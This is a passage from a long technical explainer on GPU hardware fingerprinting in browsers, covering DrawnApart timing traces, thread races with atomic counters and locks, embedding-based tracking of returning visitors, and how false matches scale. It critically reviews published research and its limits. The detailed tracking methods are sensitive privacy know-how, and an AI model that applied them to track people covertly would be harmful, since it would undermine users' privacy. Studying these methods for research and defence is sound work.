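The *GPU* timer uses an optional WebGL feature, the disjoint timer query, in which the GPU itself measures how long a set of commands takes. The page starts a query, issues the drawing commands, ends the query and later reads the result. The readings have microsecond resolution and none of the random noise that browsers add to their other clocks. Chrome disabled the feature in version 65, after Frigo and colleagues used it in an attack in 2018, and restored it in version 70, after it began to keep websites in separate processes. SwiftShader, Google's software substitute for a GPU, doesn't support the feature, so this timer is unsuitable for a study of unknown computers.

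The researchers expected the GPU timer to be the best of the three, since activity on the CPU should hardly affect it. It was the best on ten PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, where its accuracy was 95.8 percent, against 70.0 percent for the offscreen timer. It also did better on four Apple Mac minis. On Intel's eighth-generation PCs the two timers were about equally accurate, and on the fourth generation the GPU timer reached only 15.2 percent, against 63.7 percent for the offscreen timer.

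Laor and colleagues note that the precision of the GPU timer varies widely between GPU designs, which may explain the poor result. Their account of this case is inconsistent, though, because they write that the fourth-generation hardware does not support the timer but still report an accuracy for it.

The offscreen timer may also help a tracker tell PCs apart by differences outside the GPU, because its readings include CPU and browser work that could take consistently longer on one PC than on another. The 95.8 percent from the GPU's own timer is therefore better evidence than the offscreen timer's 63.7 percent that the GPUs themselves differ.

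### The choice of stall function

A stall function repeats one mathematical operation many times. In the appendix to the conference paper, Laor and colleagues compare ten operations on three sets of Intel PCs. They used the onscreen timer and 20 points, slowing each point five times, and collected 600 traces. These are the accuracies for six of the operations:

| Operation | Gen 3 (10 PCs) | Gen 4 (23 PCs) | Gen 8 (15 PCs) |
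|---|---|---|---|
| multiplication (mul) | 93.5% | 32.7% | 30.9% |
| absolute value (abs) | 88.4% | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| power of two (exp2) | 87.0% | 27.8% | 43.6% |
| hyperbolic sine (sinh) | 89.5% | 19.5% | 32.4% |
| inverse hyperbolic tangent (atanh) | 81.8% | 19.1% | 30.6% |
| rounding towards zero (trunc) | 67.1% | 26.6% | 28.7% |

"Gen" is the generation of the Intel processor. Multiplication was best on the third and fourth generations but among the weaker choices on the eighth, where exp2 led by a clear margin. Slower operations were not necessarily more accurate. On the Gen 3 PCs, a trace took a median of 3.1 seconds with multiplication and 11.2 seconds with atanh, yet multiplication was 12 percentage points more accurate. Among Samsung phones, the best operation was raising to a power on the Galaxy S8 and S9, atanh on the S10 and multiplication on the S20.

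The hyperbolic sine ranked second to last of the ten operations on the Gen 4 PCs with the onscreen timer, but it was consistently the best on both Gen 4 and Gen 8 with the offscreen timer. Laor and colleagues suggest that contention explains the difference. The onscreen version slows one point at a time, so there is little competition for Intel's scarcer Advanced Math units. The offscreen version slows up to ten points at once, and the resulting conflicts may differ from chip to chip.

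That explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately. They could do so by reducing the offscreen traces to the ten drawings with a single slow point. If contention matters as much as they suggest, sinh should no longer perform best. On the GTX 1650 cards, which have a different design, multiplication was better than sinh even with the offscreen timer.

WebGL shaders cannot coordinate with one another, so this version can create contention only by loading many units at once. Laor and colleagues later built a much faster prototype that used a newer interface to make the units compete for a shared lock.

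### Results on 88 devices

The laboratory study covered 88 devices in nine hardware classes. The 58 Intel PCs were the four sets on which the earlier web fingerprints had failed. The four Mac minis also came from a single order and stood in the same temperature-controlled room. The 26 phones belonged to Samsung's Remote Test Lab, a service that lets developers operate real phones over the internet.

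The researchers treated each class as a separate test. They gave the raw traces to a *random forest*, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a trace with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the 40th measurement exceeded 20 milliseconds, and the forest combines the trees' results to identify a device. Random forests did better than the other standard classifiers the researchers tried, including nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines.

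The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained the random forest on four and tested it on the fifth, so that it was not tested on traces it had already learned. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time, and averaged the results. Accuracy approached its peak at about 500 training traces per device.

| Devices | GPU | Number | Base rate | Onscreen | Offscreen | GPU timer |
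|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 3 PCs (i5-3470) | Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% | 36.3% | – |
| Gen 4 PCs (i5-4590) | Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 32.7% | 63.7% | 15.2% |
| Gen 8 PCs (i5-8500) | Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 42.2% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| Gen 10 PCs (i5-10500) | Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | – | 70.0% | 95.8% |
| Apple Mac mini | Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0% | – | 46.9% | 73.1% |
| Galaxy S8, S8+ | Mali-G71 | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% | – | – |
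| Galaxy S9, S9+ | Mali-G72 | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Galaxy S10e, S10, S10+ | Mali-G76 | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% | – | – |
| Galaxy S20, S20 Ultra | Mali-G77 | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% | – | – |

Every figure is above the base rate, most by a wide margin. Laor and colleagues summarise each result as a *gain*, the accuracy divided by the base rate. The gain cannot exceed the number of devices, so a higher gain doesn't always mean that the method worked better. The gain was 9.3 out of a possible 10 for the Gen 3 PCs, which is close to perfect, but only 14.7 out of a possible 23 for the Gen 4 PCs.

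The phone accuracies were lower, and they are also weaker evidence than they appear because each phone class mixes two or three models, which share a graphics chip but differ in screen, battery and size. The Galaxy S8 class had six phones of two models, so a classifier that recognised only the model would be right 33.3 percent of the time. DrawnApart reached 36.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the five tests, which is almost no evidence that it can distinguish individual S8s. The same calculation gives 37.5 percent for the three models in the S10 class, where DrawnApart reached 54.1 percent. Only the S20 class had an accuracy far above what recognising the model could explain.

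The results above come from Chrome. The researchers also tested 16 of the Gen 4 PCs in four other browsers built on the same code, using the offscreen timer. Accuracy was 34.6 percent in Edge and about 31 percent in Brave, Opera and Yandex, against a base rate of 6.25 percent.

They also tested whether the fingerprint comes from the graphics chip or the rest of the PC. When they swapped the hard drives of two Gen 3 computers, the classifier still identified both machines correctly. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, which contain the integrated GPUs, and the classifier identified each PC as the one its processor had come from. This makes it unlikely that the drive, mainboard, power supply or cooling produced the fingerprint of these two PCs. The test doesn't separate the GPU from the CPU, because both are on the chip that moved, but swapping the separate GTX 1650 cards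 would.

### Why the laboratory figures are upper bounds

Laor and colleagues present their laboratory results as an upper bound on DrawnApart's accuracy, partly because they could tune the method to each class of hardware. The Gen 3 PCs scored 93.0 percent with the onscreen timer but 36.3 percent with the offscreen timer. A website that doesn't know what hardware its next visitor has must choose settings that work tolerably for everyone and that visitors won't notice. In the laboratory, the researchers could also ignore slowdowns and use features that only some browsers support.

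Training also used more data than a website could usually collect from a visitor. On the Gen 3 PCs, 500 traces with multiplication would take about 26 minutes of continuous measurement per machine, and few people spend that long on one page while their computer does nothing else. The test PCs were idle apart from the measurements, but a visitor's GPU may also be playing a video or drawing other tabs, which would disturb the timings.

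The classifier also worked with a closed set. Every trace it had to identify came from a PC it had been trained on, and it always labeled the trace as one of those PCs. Websites constantly get visits from new devices, and a classifier of this kind would label each of them as a known device. The sets were also small. Telling ten PCs apart without error requires only log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, while the 534 volunteers' devices with the same renderer string would require just over nine. Laor and colleagues found that DrawnApart was much less accurate on the volunteers' devices than in the laboratory.

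The five-part test may have been easier than recognising a PC on another day. Traces recorded in one session can share temporary features, such as the state of the driver since the last restart, and the classifier could have relied on these if its training and test traces came from the same sessions. Restarting the Gen 3 PCs did reduce its accuracy considerably. Temperature seems to matter less. Laor and colleagues found no effect between 26.4 and 37°C, but they did not test temperatures outside that range or control the voltage supplied to the GPUs.

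## Making execution units compete for a shared resource

Browsers coarsen the clocks that DrawnApart depends on, so each drawing usually has to last a millisecond or more before the differences between execution units become measurable. A page can avoid this problem by making the units compete for a shared resource and recording the order in which they get it. This is closer to the arbiter PUF, whose final circuit registers which signal arrived first without measuring how long either took.

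Unlike WebGL's vertex and fragment shaders, compute shaders can coordinate with one another. The page starts many copies, called threads, of one small program, and all of them can read and write the same memory.

### Counters and locks

Suppose a counter in shared memory holds 7 and two threads each want to add 1. Each thread has to read the value, add 1 and write the result back. If both read 7 before either writes, both write 8, and one increment is lost. An *atomic operation* prevents this because it appears instantaneous to all other threads, so none of them can read or write the counter halfway through. Atomic addition also returns the value the counter held before the addition. One thread therefore receives 7, the other receives 8, and the counter ends at 9, so the returned values show the order in which the threads' additions took place.

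Threads can also race for a *lock*, or mutex, which only one of them can hold at a time. Threads that fail to get the lock have to try again, which adds to the contention, whereas in a counter race every thread gets a number on its first attempt.

A thread's place in the order depends on both how quickly its execution unit works and how far its request travels. On Nvidia GPUs, the L2 cache performs atomic additions to memory shared by the whole chip, and some SMs are nearer than others to a given slice of that cache. The GPU may also start some threads before others. Much of the order can therefore be the same on every card of a model, and only differences from that shared order help to identify an individual card.

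### An invented race with four units

Suppose two cards, A and B, each have four execution units. All four units start each round together and try to increment one counter. These are their usual arrival times, in nanoseconds after the start:

| Card | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 205 | 200 | 215 | 210 |
| B | 210 | 208 | 200 | 214 |

The counter starts at 0 and keeps counting through three rounds. In the third round, random delays hold up unit 1 on card A by 7 nanoseconds and unit 2 on card B by 3. The units receive these numbers:

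| Round | Card A, units 1 to 4 | Card B, units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 3 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 7, 6 | 6, 5, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 10, 8, 11, 9 | 9, 10, 8, 11 |

The twelve numbers from a card are its trace. A classifier can easily distinguish the two cards because unit 2 arrives first in every round on card A, while unit 3 does on card B. The delays in round 3 changed the order only among units that usually arrive close together. Repeating the race shows which positions in the order are reliable.

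Four units can finish in 24 orders, so one round can carry at most 4.6 bits of information. The limit is 21.8 bits with ten threads and 1,684 bits with 256. In practice, a round carries far less, because cards of the same model tend to produce similar orders and noise changes the order of units that finish at nearly the same time.

The order also leaves out information that timings would contain. Unit 2 on card A would receive the same numbers whether it won by one nanosecond or by fifty. If the whole card slowed down by 10 percent, the order would not change. This should make a race less sensitive to changes in clock frequency, but it also means a race cannot show whether one card is faster overall than another.

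### The WebGL 2.0 Compute prototypes

The first browser experiments used WebGL 2.0 Compute, an experimental extension of WebGL. In an undergraduate thesis, *Fingerprinting With Atomic Counters in Upcoming Web Graphics Compute APIs*, Jiang (2020) used a counter to reveal the order in which a GPU draws the pixels of an image. The shader for each pixel incremented the counter and used the number it received to set the pixel's shade of grey, so the earliest pixels were black and the latest were white.

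The Nvidia GTX 1060 divided large images into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, the GTX 1070 and 1080 into blocks of 256 by 512, and the RTX 2080 Super into squares of 512 by 512. All the Intel integrated GPUs drew in the same overall pattern. Jiang compared different models rather than identical cards, so these results only support identifying a GPU's type. The patterns also varied slightly between runs.

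In a prototype published in 2022, Laor and colleagues tested a lock race on identical machines. All the threads tried to take one lock, and the program recorded the order in which they succeeded. On the ten Gen 3 PCs, the classifier identified the right machine 98 percent of the time, from traces that took 150 milliseconds to collect. The onscreen timer had reached 93.0 percent on the same PCs, with a median collection time of 8 seconds. With multiplication as the stall function, the onscreen timer needed only 3.1 seconds, which was still about 20 times as long as the race took.

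Ordinary visitors were not exposed to this attack. Jiang's volunteers had to install a test version of Chrome on Windows and change two settings, and Laor and colleagues had to start Chrome with a special command-line option. Chrome disabled the interface in 2020, and developers turned to WebGPU instead. Laor and colleagues expected a similar race to work there.

### LockedApart

Laor and Oren (2025) confirmed this in a conference poster, *LockedApart*. Their web page starts a number of threads that share a lock, and each thread tries to take the lock as many times as there are threads. When a thread succeeds, it increments a shared counter and writes the new value in its own place in a shared list. The finished list is the trace. On a GPU with few execution units, the page can run several of these races and join their lists into a longer trace.

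The researchers tested six identical Windows PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards and four Samsung Galaxy S23 phones. The PCs ran one race with 256 threads, and the phones ran ten races with ten threads each. A GTX 1650 has only 14 SMs, so many of the 256 threads must have shared an SM, and the race was between threads, not strictly between execution units.

Laor and Oren collected 750 LockedApart traces for each evaluation and used a random forest with five-part testing, as in the DrawnApart study. They compared the two methods on the same devices:

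| Devices | Browser | Speed compared with DrawnApart | Accuracy compared with DrawnApart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 PCs, GTX 1650 | Chrome | 16 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 PCs, GTX 1650 | Brave | 16 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 phones, Galaxy S23 | Chrome | 310 times | 1.8 times |

DrawnApart took about 16 seconds per trace on the phones, while LockedApart took only about 50 milliseconds. The difference in accuracy on the phones is less certain. Samsung's remote testing service limits session length, so the researchers collected only 62 DrawnApart traces. DrawnApart needs about 500 per device for its best accuracy, so the shortage may explain part of its poor result.

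LockedApart's accuracy was also modest in absolute terms. Laor and Oren's accuracy chart ends at 60 percent, so no result can be much higher. On the PCs in Chrome, LockedApart was 1.5 times as accurate as DrawnApart, so DrawnApart can't have scored much more than 40 percent. In earlier tests on ten PCs with the same processor and card, DrawnApart scored 70.0 and 95.8 percent, depending on the timer. The later comparison used six PCs, which should be easier to tell apart than ten, but the browser versions differed and the measurement settings may have too. LockedApart is clearly faster, but it has not matched DrawnApart's best accuracy on this hardware.

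Laor and Oren call their results preliminary. They plan to test larger groups of identical machines and more GPU models, and to find out how accuracy changes as the training traces age.

### AtomicIncrement

Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) ran a much larger test using a counter instead of a lock. Their method, AtomicIncrement, introduced in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, makes threads race to read and increment one global counter. The numbers they read show the order in which they reached it. A classifier identified the right device from a pool of 500 with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. The accuracy remained stable under various device conditions in an analysis of more than two million fingerprints, and the researchers describe the method's computational impact as low.

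This is strong evidence that a counter race can recognise devices in a large group, but weaker evidence of individual identification than a smaller test on identical machines. Jiang's images show that counters reveal differences between GPU models, which could account for some of the 70 percent. A classifier that recognised only the type of GPU would have to guess among devices of the same type, so it would need about 350 distinguishable types among the 500 devices to be right 70 percent of the time. Unless the pool was that varied, the classifier must also have learned something about individual devices.

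The clearest evidence that races can distinguish identical GPUs comes from the ten Gen 3 PCs and from H200 data-centre cards. Tee and Happel used an improved counter race to tell the H200s apart.

### Speed, scheduling and browser support

The shorter running time would matter to a tracker because many page visits are brief. Laor and colleagues collected DrawnApart traces from each volunteer's computer in batches of seven, and each batch took about 12 seconds. They note that this makes the method less suitable for pages that load for only a moment, such as the redirect chains behind online advertising. A race lasting 50 or 150 milliseconds would fit more easily into such a visit.

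Races depend even more than DrawnApart on the GPU assigning work predictably. If the GPU shuffles the work, DrawnApart's sorted timings can still differ slightly between cards, but the sorted results of a single race would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on for every card. Several rounds would preserve a little more information if each thread stayed on the same unit throughout the run. The page could then detect, for example, whether one unit won every round or the winner kept changing, though not which unit it was.

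WebGL still has wider browser support than WebGPU, but the gap has narrowed. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) describes WebGPU as deployed in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari, with differences between platforms. A WebGPU benchmark run by volunteers finished in 87 percent of attempts in Edge, 76 percent in Chrome, 72 percent in Safari and 61 percent in Firefox. Success depended strongly on whether the browser revealed the GPU's manufacturer. The benchmark finished in 402 of 413 attempts on devices that reported an Intel GPU, but in only 84 of 462 where the manufacturer was unknown. It did not include LockedApart or AtomicIncrement, so these figures don't measure how often a race would identify a device.

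There is little sign so far that websites run such races when a page loads. Santos-Grueiro loaded the home pages of popular sites and recorded 7,477 successful visits. Only 56 involved WebGPU, mostly through availability checks or unused code in a script, and none submitted work to the GPU. The crawler did not click or log in, so it would have missed a race that started at a login page.

### Why coarser clocks do little against a race

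Every number in a DrawnApart trace is a clock reading, so rounding the browser's clock or adding random noise to it degrades the whole trace. These changes don't affect a race trace, because it contains no clock readings. In the invented example, the counter correctly orders units that arrive only two nanoseconds apart, and the page can read the numbers at any time after the race. To disrupt the fingerprint, a browser would have to interfere with the race itself, for example by changing which unit runs which thread.

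Order alone does not always reveal much, though. Santos-Grueiro tried to detect whether something else was using the GPU from only the order or category of events, without their times. The best score was 0.575, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That task is different from fingerprinting, but the result shows that a method may stop working without timing. LockedApart and AtomicIncrement work because the GPU itself determines the order as the threads compete.

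Atomic counters can also provide a new clock. Jiang had the GPU draw a 300-by-300-pixel image, in which the shaders for 89,999 pixels each incremented a shared counter 3,000 times. The shader for the remaining pixel read the counter, calculated a series of sines and read the counter again. The difference between the two readings generally grew in proportion to the number of sines, so the counter could measure elapsed time.

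Computing one sine took as long as about 1.5 counter increments on most of the Intel GPUs and between 760 and 1,600 on the Nvidia cards. The Nvidia figures are probably higher because those cards increment the counter faster, not because they are slower at sines. Users can sometimes notice the method, since some cards froze or turned the screen black when each pixel had to count beyond 5,000. But it needs no timing function from the browser, so a page could still time work on the GPU even if the browser removed every official clock.

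## Recognising a device again from noisy timings

The numbers from a timed drawing or a race between threads vary from run to run, even on one device. Laor and colleagues give three reasons why DrawnApart's traces vary: each measurement has some random error, the browser's clock moves in steps, and other tasks run at the same time. To recognise a returning visitor, a tracker therefore has to decide whether two different traces are similar enough to come from one device, rather than look for an identical trace.

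The random forest from the laboratory study is poorly suited to tracking, because it needs hundreds of traces from each device and a tracker would have to retrain it for every new visitor.

### Turning a trace into an embedding

For ordinary visitors, Laor and colleagues instead trained a neural network, in two stages, to convert each trace into an *embedding*, a vector of 256 numbers. Embeddings should lie close together if their traces come from the same device and far apart otherwise.

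The first stage trained an ordinary classifier. The researchers normalised the 1,024 timings in each trace and arranged them in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns. If the timings are in numerical order, each row holds the 32 drawings in which five of the ten points keep the same settings, stalled or not, and the other five go through every combination. The researchers then trained a convolutional network, which is designed to find local patterns in images, to identify the device that produced each grid. An automated search for the best network design took 48 hours on a server with four graphics cards. The network it selected identified the right device for 35.6 percent of its training traces and 33.8 percent of traces held back for checking, so it had done more than memorise the examples.

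In the second stage, the researchers removed the network's last layer, which had one output for each known device, and trained the rest with *triplet loss*. Schroff and colleagues had developed this version of the method for recognising faces. Each training example consists of three traces: an anchor, a second trace from the same device and a third from a different device. The usual formula for the loss is

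*L* = max(0, *d*₊ − *d*₋ + *m*),

where *d*₊ is the squared distance from the anchor's embedding to that of the same device, *d*₋ is the squared distance to that of the other device, and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the other device is farther away than the same device by at least the margin. Until then, training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second pair apart.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and *d*₊ is 0.5. If *d*₋ is 0.9, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the example. If *d*₋ is 0.6, the other device is farther away but not by enough, and the loss is 0.1. Laor and colleagues trained only on examples like the second, called *semi-hard*, and left out those in which the other device was closer than the same device.

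To identify a new trace, the tracker computes the trace's embedding and finds the closest one in its records, a method called *nearest-neighbour* matching. The tracker can add a new device by storing a few of its embeddings, without retraining the network. This works only if the network produces useful embeddings for devices that weren't in its training data.

### The field study

The researchers tested this on volunteers who had installed a Chrome extension from AmIUnique. Between January and July 2021, the extension collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices, usually one per device every four hours. Each fingerprint contained some ordinary browser attributes and seven DrawnApart traces. All devices used the offscreen timer, ten points and the hyperbolic sine as the stall function.

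The researchers trained the network on 714 devices, chosen at random from those that had supplied more than 28 fingerprints in the first five weeks. They then measured how often it could identify a device from its timings, without the renderer string or any other attribute.

| Test | Best match correct | Correct device in top 10 | Base rate for best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, January, devices used in training | 28.88% | 68.70% | 1.00% |
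| Random split, January, other devices | 28.28% | 67.15% | 1.22% |
| Random split, February and March | 23.33% | 58.83% | 0.64% |
| One earlier collection per device | 5.44% | 19.95% | 0.05% |
| Five earlier collections per device | 7.11% | 26.75% | 0.05% |
| Ten earlier collections per device | 9.22% | 31.09% | 0.05% |

In a random split, the tracker stores a randomly chosen 80 percent of the traces and has to identify the rest. The first two rows are almost equal, which is good evidence that the network works on new devices and has learned something general about how traces from one device resemble each other.

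The last three rows are closer to what a website could do. The tracker stored only the first one, five or ten collections from each device, with seven traces in each, and had to identify everything that device sent later in February and March. Accuracy was much lower than in the random split of the same data. A random split lets the tracker compare a visit with later visits as well as earlier ones, which no real tracker can do. It also gives the tracker far more data on some devices. Judging by the base rate of 0.64 percent, the most frequent contributor supplied nearly 300 of the 46,293 fingerprints from that period, so the tracker would have stored over 200 collections from that contributor.

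Like the laboratory tests, this one used a closed set of devices, so the tracker never had to recognise that a visitor was new.

### A hundred times better than guessing

In one earlier collection, the best match was right more than a hundred times as often as a random guess, but still wrong in nearly 95 percent of cases. Both figures are possible because the pool was large. The base rate implies about 1,960 devices, so a random guess would be right once in 1,960 attempts. Suppose a trace allowed the tracker to rule out all but 18 of them. A guess among those 18 would be right 5.6 percent of the time, which is 109 times as often as a random guess from the whole pool.

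Picking out one device among 1,960 takes 10.9 bits, and the 109-fold improvement supplies 6.8 of them. Other attributes, such as time zone and screen size, could supply some or all of the missing 4.1 bits, provided they differ among the remaining candidates. This is why Laor and colleagues present DrawnApart as one signal among several for diverse devices, not as a complete identifier.

Accuracy can also be high partly because there are few devices to tell apart. Volunteers with the Yandex browser supplied 0.5 percent of the traces from February and March, and in a random split of these the network was right 89.7 percent of the time. But there were so few of these devices that always naming the most common one would have been right 27.6 percent of the time, so the network was only about three times as accurate as this base rate.

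### Linking fingerprints that change

Ordinary browser attributes have no measurement noise, but they change over time. *FP-STALKER* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that tracks browsers through these changes. It classifies each new fingerprint as either a changed version of a stored one or the fingerprint of a browser not yet recorded.

Vastel (2019) extended this work in a doctoral thesis, *Traçage versus Sécurité*, which studied 122,350 fingerprints from 2,346 browsers over more than two years. About half of the browsers changed their fingerprint in less than five days. Some changes are automatic, such as a browser update. Others depend on where the computer is, such as a new time zone or an external monitor, or on the user's choices, such as blocking cookies. Browsers also vary widely in how often they change. More than half never changed their screen resolution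 during the study, but a tenth changed it every three days on average, probably because they ran on laptops that people regularly connected to a monitor.

The more accurate version of FP-Stalker combines fixed rules with a random forest:

1. It compares the new fingerprint with the last two from each known browser. It discards candidates with a different operating system, platform or type of browser, those with a newer browser version, and those that differ in a few stable attributes such as the canvas picture.
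2. If it finds an exact match, and all exact matches belong to one browser, it links the fingerprint to that browser. If they belong to several browsers, it can't tell which is right and assigns a new identifier.
3. If there is no exact match, the random forest estimates the probability that each remaining candidate comes from the same browser. The number of changed attributes matters most, followed by the time between the two fingerprints.
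4. It links the fingerprint to the most probable candidate if that probability is high enough and clearly above the next. Otherwise, it assigns a new identifier.

FP-Stalker could track a browser for an average of 54.48 days in a dataset of 98,598 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers, and it tracked 26 percent of the browsers for more than 100 days.

Laor and colleagues added a timing check between the second and third steps. They averaged the seven embeddings in each fingerprint and computed the *cosine similarity* between the new fingerprint's average and each candidate's. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds 0.15, the program links the two fingerprints without running the random forest.

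They tested both versions on fingerprints from May to July 2021, which they had not used for training. They also varied how often each device visited the imaginary website:

| Days between visits | FP-Stalker alone | With DrawnApart | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 days | 26 days | 53% |
| 3 | 17.25 days | 25.5 days | 48% |
| 4 | 17 days | 28 days | 65% |
| 5 | 17.5 days | 27.5 days | 57% |
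| 6 | 18 days | 30 days | 67% |
| 7 | 17.5 days | 28 days | 60% |

With weekly visits, the median tracking time rose from 17.5 to 28 days. The largest gain, from 18 to 30 days with visits six days apart, amounts to only two more visits, so the differences between the rows are probably not meaningful. All the times are shorter than FP-Stalker's original 54 days, partly because the test period lasted only 66 days and because browsers had dropped Flash, which revealed a list of installed fonts.

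The extra tracking time comes from recognising browsers after something in their fingerprints has changed, which is the only time the program uses DrawnApart. Laor and colleagues thought that FP-Stalker's conditions were too strict and rejected too many fingerprints from the right browser, and the timing check allows the program to accept more of them. None of the gain comes from telling identically configured machines apart, because if a fingerprint exactly matches those of two different browsers, the published algorithm assigns a new identifier before it reaches the timing check.

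It may also accept more wrong matches. Pairs of different devices had an average similarity of 0.09, only slightly below the threshold of 0.15, so many of them must have exceeded it unless their similarities were tightly clustered. The program accepts the first candidate above the threshold, without checking whether a later one is more similar.

Tracking duration doesn't measure accuracy, since a program that gave every browser the same identifier would never lose track of any of them. Vastel therefore also measured *ownership*, the share of a chain of linked fingerprints that really comes from one browser. Laor and colleagues report the combined program's tracking duration but not its ownership. The gain from 17.5 to 28 days therefore shows that the program kept the same identifier for longer, but not how often it mixed in visits from other browsers.

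Better linking rules can also extend tracking without any GPU measurements. In *ThresholdFP*, Şamlıoğlu, Taşçı and colleagues (2025) gave each browser attribute a score that is higher the less often the attribute changes. Their program adds up the scores of the changed attributes, including earlier changes in the same chain, and accepts the new fingerprint if the total stays below a threshold. It reached average tracking times of 55.7 and 50.1 days on two datasets. These figures are not comparable with DrawnApart's 28 days, because the program compares a fingerprint only with earlier ones from the same user's account. Şamlıoğlu and colleagues also report that Pugliese and colleagues doubled FP-Stalker's average tracking time by choosing attributes more carefully and ignoring version numbers.

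### How long a GPU fingerprint lasts

A hardware fingerprint should help most when the browser's attributes have changed but the GPU has not. To check how stable the traces were, Laor and colleagues compared the average embedding from each device's first visit with those from its later visits. The similarity fell slightly over time, but for more than 130 days it stayed, on average, far above the 0.09 similarity between different devices.

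This shows that the timings contain a lasting signal, but not that a tracker could still identify most devices after 130 days. A tracker picks the wrong device if just one of the thousands of others happens to be more similar than the right one, even if the average other device is less similar.

In the field study, consecutive visits from the same device were slightly less similar on average if the browser had been updated between them, but still much more similar than visits from different devices. In the laboratory, by contrast, a classifier trained only on the latest release of Chrome 80 was about 90 percent accurate on six releases of version 80 but about 60 percent accurate on four releases of version 81. Chrome's developers had made more than 10,000 changes between the two versions, several hundred of them to code for the GPU or WebGL.

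Training on traces from both versions restored the accuracy to about 90 percent on all ten. The chips still differed in a recognisable way, but the classifier had to learn how those differences appeared in each version. A tracker could do this by collecting new traces after each major update, though it would need another way to recognise some returning devices to label their traces.

Restarting the computer was a more serious problem. The researchers trained a classifier on the ten Gen 3 PCs, restarted them and collected new traces. Accuracy on the new traces was 50.3 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance and 93.0 percent for the best laboratory result. The fingerprint stayed stable on some PCs but changed considerably with each restart on others, for unknown reasons. A restart doesn't alter the chip, so the classifier must have relied partly on temporary features of a session. The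 field study did not record restarts, but many must have happened over several months, so its results include their effect.

Laor and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise a device after its browser had been restarted. For 24 days, they repeatedly opened a browser on 21 of the Gen 4 PCs, collected traces for 20 or 40 minutes depending on the timer, closed it and waited four hours. They trained a classifier on the first four rounds and tested it on all the later ones. Accuracy declined slightly over time in Chrome and stayed stable in Firefox. It was always above the base rate but lower than in the main laboratory tests, and the researchers suggest that the repeated restarts may be the reason.

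Temperature made no difference within the laboratory's range of 26.4 to 37°C. Nobody tested whether the fingerprint survives reinstalling the operating system. The field study could not show this either way because the extension creates a random identifier each time it is installed. A PC with both reinstalled would therefore count as a new device, and if the network correctly matched it to its old traces, the study would count the match as an error.

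### False matches among many devices

Laor and colleagues write that two traces are almost certainly from the same device if their embeddings are less than 0.65 apart, but they warn that relying on this distance alone could produce an unacceptable number of false links. Both can be true because a tracker compares each new trace with many devices, at most one of which is the right one.

Let *p* be the probability that a comparison with a wrong device produces a match, and let *N* be the number of other devices on record. The expected number of false matches per visit is then *pN*. Laor and colleagues do not report a value for *p*, so the values in this table are only illustrations:

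| Chance of a false match per comparison | False matches per visit, 2,550 devices | False matches per visit, 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

If a test wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, comparing each visit with 100,000 devices would produce about 100 false matches and at most one correct match. To average one false match in every ten visits, the tracker would need an error rate of one in a million. Requiring a closer match would reduce false matches, but the tracker would then miss more visits from the right device, because noise sometimes makes traces from the same device quite different.

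Even without timing data, FP-Stalker becomes less accurate and slower at this scale. Li and Cao (2020), in *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?*, tested it on data from a European website with 1.3 million browsers. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of true links that it finds. When the number of stored fingerprints rose from 100,000 to one million, the F1 score of the simpler, rule-based version fell from 86.1 to 75.9 percent, even though Li and Cao allowed it ten candidates per fingerprint. Each search slowed from about 100 milliseconds to one second, while advertising auctions often require an answer within 100 milliseconds. The random-forest version could not handle more than about 300,000 fingerprints.

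Some of the false links joined devices with clearly different hardware, such as two Samsung phones of different models. GPU timings might reveal such a mistake, but the combined program would not use them to catch it. If the similarity is too low, the program passes the candidate to the random forest, which can still accept it.

Laor and colleagues expect DrawnApart to work with hundreds of thousands of devices. Searching the embeddings should be fast enough, since existing software can search millions of them in under a millisecond. They say a tracker would limit false matches by first narrowing the search with the renderer string, screen resolution and other attributes, then comparing timings only among the devices that remain. If 50 other devices remained out of 100,000, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 0.05 false matches per visit.

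The reply is reasonable, but they have not tested it at that scale, and narrowing the search makes each remaining comparison harder because the devices left mostly have the same type of GPU. In the field study, the embeddings of devices with the same renderer string were closer together than those of other devices. If the error rate among such devices were one in 100, the same 50 devices would produce 0.5 false matches per visit on average.

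Common hardware also makes the search harder to narrow. In the field study, the largest group of devices sharing a renderer string had 534 members, 21 percent of the total. Among 100,000 devices with the same mix, that string alone would leave about 21,000 candidates. The tracker would have to eliminate nearly all of them using other attributes, many of which may have changed since the last visit.

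## Checking whether a browser is lying about its GPU

Websites also use fingerprints to check logins, so some thieves now copy fingerprints along with passwords. A renderer string is just text, so it is easy to copy. Laor and colleagues propose using GPU timings to test whether the string is true.

### Copied fingerprints

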